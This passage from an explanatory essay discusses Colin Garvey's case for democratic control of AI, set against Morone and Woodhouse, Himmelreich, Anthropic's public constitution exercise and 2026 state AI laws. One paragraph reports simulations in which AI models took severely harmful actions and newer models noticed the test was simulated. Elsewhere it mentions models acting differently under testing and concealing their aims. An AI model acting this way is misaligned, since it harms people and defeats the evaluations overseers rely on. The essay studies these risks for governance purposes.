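The damage in these incidents was limited, so Anthropic could learn from them. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in a 2002 paper that existential risks offer no such chance, because seeing what happens, limiting the damage and learning from experience can't work if the first failure kills everyone. People would have to foresee the threat and pay to prevent it. Humanity's survival so far would also be weak evidence of safety, since an extinct species has nobody left to study its record.

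This objection is decisive against ordinary trial and error, but Morone and Woodhouse began from nearly the same worry. They propose making errors survivable before running the trials, by containing the technology, limiting its size or use, or banning the most dangerous versions. If a failure can't be contained, their approach allows a complete ban.

The reply works only if people can tell beforehand which trials are survivable, and if they can learn enough about large failures from small ones. Recombinant DNA met both conditions, but large nuclear reactors did not. Engineers could not guarantee that a containment building would hold after a meltdown, and even several deliberate meltdowns would have covered only a few of the ways one could unfold. Morone and Woodhouse think this is largely why the argument over nuclear power continued after the one over genetic engineering died down.

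AI is easier to test than a reactor in one respect, because researchers can run a model through a dangerous scenario thousands of times. But the results may not carry over to real use. When Anthropic simulated the Mythos 5 incident, that model took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs, and two newer models did so in roughly 30%. The newer models did so only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated, so Anthropic was cautious about what the figures implied for the real world. The tests in which volunteers swallowed bacteria did not have this problem, because bacteria do not behave differently when someone is testing them.

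Morone and Woodhouse admit that they know little about what to do when errors could be catastrophic and information about them is poor. They mainly suggest rehearsing in simulations, as pilots do, but this helps less with an AI system that may act differently in a rehearsal. The remaining option is the rule the NIH applied to its six forbidden classes of experiment, which allowed an experiment only if someone could show that the precautions were sufficient. The NIH could drop its bans after six years because the test results were reassuring and most scientists believed them. For the most capable AI models, a ban might have to last until researchers have tests they trust as much.

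## What public participation does Garvey call for, and how was the work received?

Garvey wants the public to share control over decisions such as whether to ban the riskiest AI research, as the NIH did with six kinds of genetic experiment, and when to lift the ban. He does not want to leave these decisions to AI companies and the experts who advise them. He calls this shared control political democratization. Economic democratization, by contrast, only gives more people access to a product or tool.

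### Access and control

By 2018 Microsoft, Google and IBM had all adopted the "democratization" of AI as a goal. Garvey pointed out that in practice they were offering code libraries and other developer tools free online, and he could not see how this differed from the older freeware and open-access movements. Free tools now let a student build software that once took a corporate research department, but they give the student no more say in what Google builds or whom it sells to.

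Later writers have drawn finer distinctions. *Democratising AI* (Elizabeth Seger and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes four meanings of the term, which are wider use, wider participation in development, wider distribution of profits, and shared governance. Garvey's economic democratization covers the first two, and his political democratization is the fourth. *"Democratizing" artificial intelligence in medicine and healthcare* (Rubeis, Dubbala and Metzler, 2022) analyzed 35 articles and also found four clusters of meaning, only one of which concerned democratic governance. Most of the others treated patients mainly as consumers.

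Access can even reduce control. One of Garvey's twenty questions is how easily a technology's makers can recall it. A company that publishes a model's weights, the numbers anyone needs to run it, cannot take them back. Such a release would deserve a high score for economic democratization but close to the lowest for recall.

*AI Narrative Breakdown. A Critical Assessment of Power and Promise* (2026) agrees with Garvey that "democratization" usually means access for businesses. Unlike Garvey, it considers democratic control of large AI systems illusory, because they take so much expertise, organization and energy to build, and it compares them to nuclear power. This argument confuses operating a system with deciding whether it may operate. Only a trained crew can run a reactor, but Austrians voted in 1978 not to open a completed one at Zwentendorf.

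### Four barriers and some remedies

In his 2018 paper, Garvey named four barriers to political democratization. He promises strategies for overcoming barriers in his dissertation's abstract but doesn't describe any there, so the best available guide is the suggestions he gave Stanford HAI in 2020. Most of them fit the four barriers, though he did not present them as answers to those barriers.

The first barrier is that people who think AI's course is fixed can only be for it or against it. Garvey's remedy is to educate the public honestly about the risks. Media coverage of medical AI leaves room for this. Frost and Carter (2020), in *Reporting of screening and diagnostic AI rarely acknowledges ethical, legal, and social implications*, examined 136 news articles, press releases and other pieces from the year to March 2020. All but one mentioned benefits, and only nine mentioned ethical, legal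 or social implications, such as who is liable for a wrong diagnosis. Garvey doesn't say who should do the educating, which is awkward because he distrusts how experts define the risks.

Armies and companies make closed, top-down decisions about AI, and Garvey wants the public to take part in deciding what AI is needed and where. To remedy privacy violations, he would have representatives of the public present when decisions are made. But he doesn't specify who would choose them, or whether they could block a decision or only object to it. These details matter because a representative appointed by the company may not want to object, and one with a single vote on a board of twelve will usually lose.

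Speed is the third barrier, because it discourages precautions and leaves organizations no time to respond to harm. Garvey's remedy is policy that slows innovation until social institutions can cope. This seems to be a change of mind, since he wrote in 2018 that better decision making might do more good than ethics codes or laws restricting particular technologies. It is hard to see how a government could slow AI without such laws.

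The last barrier is conflicts of interest in industry self-governance. Garvey's example was the Partnership on AI, a group that large technology companies founded in 2016. His 2020 remedies are weakest here. He wants leaders at Stanford and elsewhere to resist the incentives of global capitalism, fund research on poor people's problems, and advance AI for the public good even when it cuts into profits. This is mostly an appeal to conscience, so his own complaint that an ethical label doesn't solve a problem applies to it too. He does better in the twenty questions, where he asks for well-funded monitoring by groups with different interests.

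### The forgotten debates

Stanford HAI also asked Garvey how well society was deliberating about AI. He thought it could do more, and he pointed to past debates. Excitement about AI has roughly twice ended in disappointment and a crash, known as an AI winter. Each boom brought widespread public debate. In the 1950s and 1960s people argued about cybernetics and automation, and in 1984 the Association for Computing Machinery included social scientists' panels on AI in its main conference. People forgot these debates when the booms ended. Concern about nuclear technology was more continuous, and Garvey believes it influenced the course of the nuclear industry.

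Garvey knows this history well, and his study of American AI won an early-career prize from the Society for the History of Technology. But the history is mixed evidence for participation. The lively debate of the 1980s had so little lasting effect that a new one may not achieve much either.

The forgetting also has an innocent explanation. The AI of the 1980s did not work well enough to do much harm, so people had little reason to keep worrying about it, whereas nuclear reactors kept running and occasionally failed. The American nuclear industry also had a permanent regulator that held public hearings. Unlike a conference panel, a regulator has staff who keep files and stay on after the public loses interest. Garvey's history therefore seems to support lasting institutions more than it supports more conversation.

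### Are crowds wise about AI?

Garvey's fundamental claim is that democratic decision making produces more intelligent outcomes overall than the alternatives. He insists this isn't mob rule, because the framework includes prudence, and he appeals to the wisdom of crowds, which he thinks can emerge when people interact.

The best-known mathematical argument for this comes from the Marquis de Condorcet, in 1785. Suppose a group votes on a question that has a right answer, and each voter independently has a 60% chance of getting it right. A majority of 11 voters will be right about 75% of the time, and a majority of 101 about 98% of the time. But if each voter has only a 40% chance, the figures fall to 25% and 2%. Adding people helps only if each is more likely to be right than wrong and they don't all make the same mistake. Interaction can make people more accurate, since they learn from each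 other, but it can also lead them to make the same mistakes.

Most citizens would probably do no better than chance at judging whether a model is concealing its aims. They might do much better at judging whether their local hospital needs an AI receptionist, because they know things about the hospital that the developer doesn't. This supports Garvey's idea that the public should help decide what AI is needed and where, but it would not support a public vote on training methods. Other questions, such as how much danger to accept and for whose benefit, have no technically correct answer. Neither Condorcet's theorem nor expertise helps with these, and the case for participation is strongest here.

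The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich (2022), in *Against “Democratizing AI”*, opposes the call to involve more people, more deeply, in more decisions about AI. He makes five objections:

- The call rests on weak grounds, because it does not answer a demand for legitimacy.
- Broad participation overlaps with existing structures of governance.
- It takes a lot of resources, which leads to injustices.
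- It is morally short-sighted and creates moral problems of its own.
- It is the wrong kind of response to the injustices that motivate it.

The most serious objections to Garvey's proposal seem to be that participation overlaps with existing regulation and that it takes time. In a country with a good privacy law, the legislature has already represented the public on personal data, and a regulator can enforce the law. Putting a citizen in company meetings would add a second, weaker form of representation. People with two jobs have little time to participate, so the retired and the well organized might end up speaking for everyone. Garvey partly concedes the objection about time, since he accepted in 2018 that some hierarchy is inevitable because decisions without it can take so long.

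Zimmermann, Zeppa and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Give Up on Democratizing AI for the Wrong Reasons*, defend the broader cause of democratizing AI. They consider eight skeptical arguments plausible at first glance but mistaken, though they allow that democratization may have drawbacks. The best reply to Himmelreich is probably that participation is redundant only if existing institutions are doing the job. When he wrote, no American agency licensed advanced AI models, so a public body with that power would not have duplicated an existing one. Organizers can also limit the cost, and the bias toward people with free time, by drawing a small panel by lot and paying its members, as courts do with juries.

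This reply doesn't answer Himmelreich's own proposal to make the administrative and executive parts of government more democratic. Himmelreich thinks the question is less whether to democratize AI than how. Garvey could accept much of this, since a representative in the room could be a public official. He would probably worry that an agency will hire its experts from the industry and come to think as the industry does. But the forgotten debates partly support Himmelreich, because agencies outlast public interest.

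### When companies ask the public

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, asked a roughly representative group of about 1,000 Americans what rules an AI model should follow. The participants used Polis, a website where people submit statements and vote on one another's, and they contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers turned the statements with broad support into a "constitution", a list of principles for training a model, and trained an experimental model on it. About half of the principles overlapped with Anthropic's own list. The exercise also led Anthropic to add a principle on respect for disability rights to the constitution for Claude 3, a commercial model it released in March 2024.

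This was a serious attempt to consult the public, and few companies had done as much, but it fell short of Garvey's standards. Participants voted once on statements without discussing them, whereas Garvey calls for deep, recurring deliberation. They also did not choose the question, and Anthropic decided which results to use.

In the same year, OpenAI took a different approach, offering ten grants of $100,000 for experiments in public input on how AI should behave. *Why most efforts towards democratic AI fall short*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that OpenAI was in effect asking how its systems could improve democracy, when it should have asked how to develop them democratically. This is a good objection, because a chatbot that summarizes a town meeting may be valuable but doesn't give the town any power over the company that made it.

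*AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) favors using AI to help the public deliberate over having AI make the decisions. It acknowledges that the evidence shows only that parts of this approach can work in carefully designed settings.

The Democracy Levels framework, which Aviv Ovadya and colleagues proposed in 2024, helps distinguish consultation from control. It ranks an organization by how much decision-making power its leaders have transferred to a democratic process. At the lowest level, the leaders decide alone. At the next, they consult the public but can ignore the result. Higher levels leave them less freedom to do so. Anthropic's exercise belongs near the bottom, because the public informed a decision that the company made. Garvey's "popular control" would have to rank much higher, though he doesn't specify how high.

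### Who decides in 2026

American states have since made some progress on closed decisions and conflicts of interest. From January 1, 2027, New York's RAISE Act will require large AI developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, according to *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, November 2026). The fine for a first violation is at most $1 million, less than 0.2% of such a company's annual revenue, so companies may comply more to protect their reputations than to avoid the fine. Illinois passed a similar law in July 2026, the first state law to require annual independent audits of these developers, starting in 2028, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) by the law firm Morrison Foerster.

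Both laws are closer to Himmelreich's approach than to Garvey's. Elected legislators decided what the companies must disclose, but the companies still write their own safety frameworks and decide what to build. In Illinois, outside auditors will check on the companies, which is a better answer to Garvey's doubts about self-governance than anything he suggested in 2020. The public will get information it can use to press for stricter laws, but will have no say in whether a particular model goes on sale.

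On November 30, 2026, OpenAI leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed something closer to Garvey's slower pace. They suggested that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and pass each limit only after showing adequate safeguards. The Next Web described the plan in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (November 2026). Altman and Brockman suggested using perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, to set the limits. Four days later, Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026). He offered to collaborate but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game.

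Limits of this kind could make AI safer, but the companies themselves would agree on them, an arrangement Garvey questioned in the Partnership on AI. Although the public has little to add to the technical dispute over perplexity, a public body could decide how much risk to accept before passing a limit, relying on the companies and independent testers for the measurements.

### Reception

Garvey was a postdoctoral fellow at Stanford in 2019 and 2020, jointly appointed at HAI and the Center for International Security and Cooperation. He spoke at the Supreme Court of California and at a Washington think tank. HAI also interviewed him, which brought his argument to a wider audience.

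The interview also announced a book based on the thesis, *Terminated? How Societies Can Avert the Coming AI Catastrophe*. An undated Stanford HAI profile, apparently written before April 2021, describes the manuscript as under review. Garvey's January 2022 CV, the latest dated reference to the book, lists it as in preparation with a new subtitle. His undated profile on Zotero, a reference manager, describes him as still working on a book about governing AI. The book's present status is unclear.

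Other scholars have cited Garvey's shorter papers. Researchers who study news coverage cite his sentiment study with Maskal. Rubeis and colleagues cite the 2018 framework paper in a passage on widening access to code libraries and developer tools, although Garvey mentioned these tools to argue that access is not enough. They cite his 2019 commentary on the Terminator Syndrome more aptly, for the view that developers and big technology companies should not control AI alone. They cite both papers in passing and do not cite the dissertation.

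No substantial review of the dissertation has come to light, and passing citations of related papers are not evidence that it influenced anyone. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum mentioned its title and 376-page length in a discussion of books about AI risk, but did not discuss its argument.
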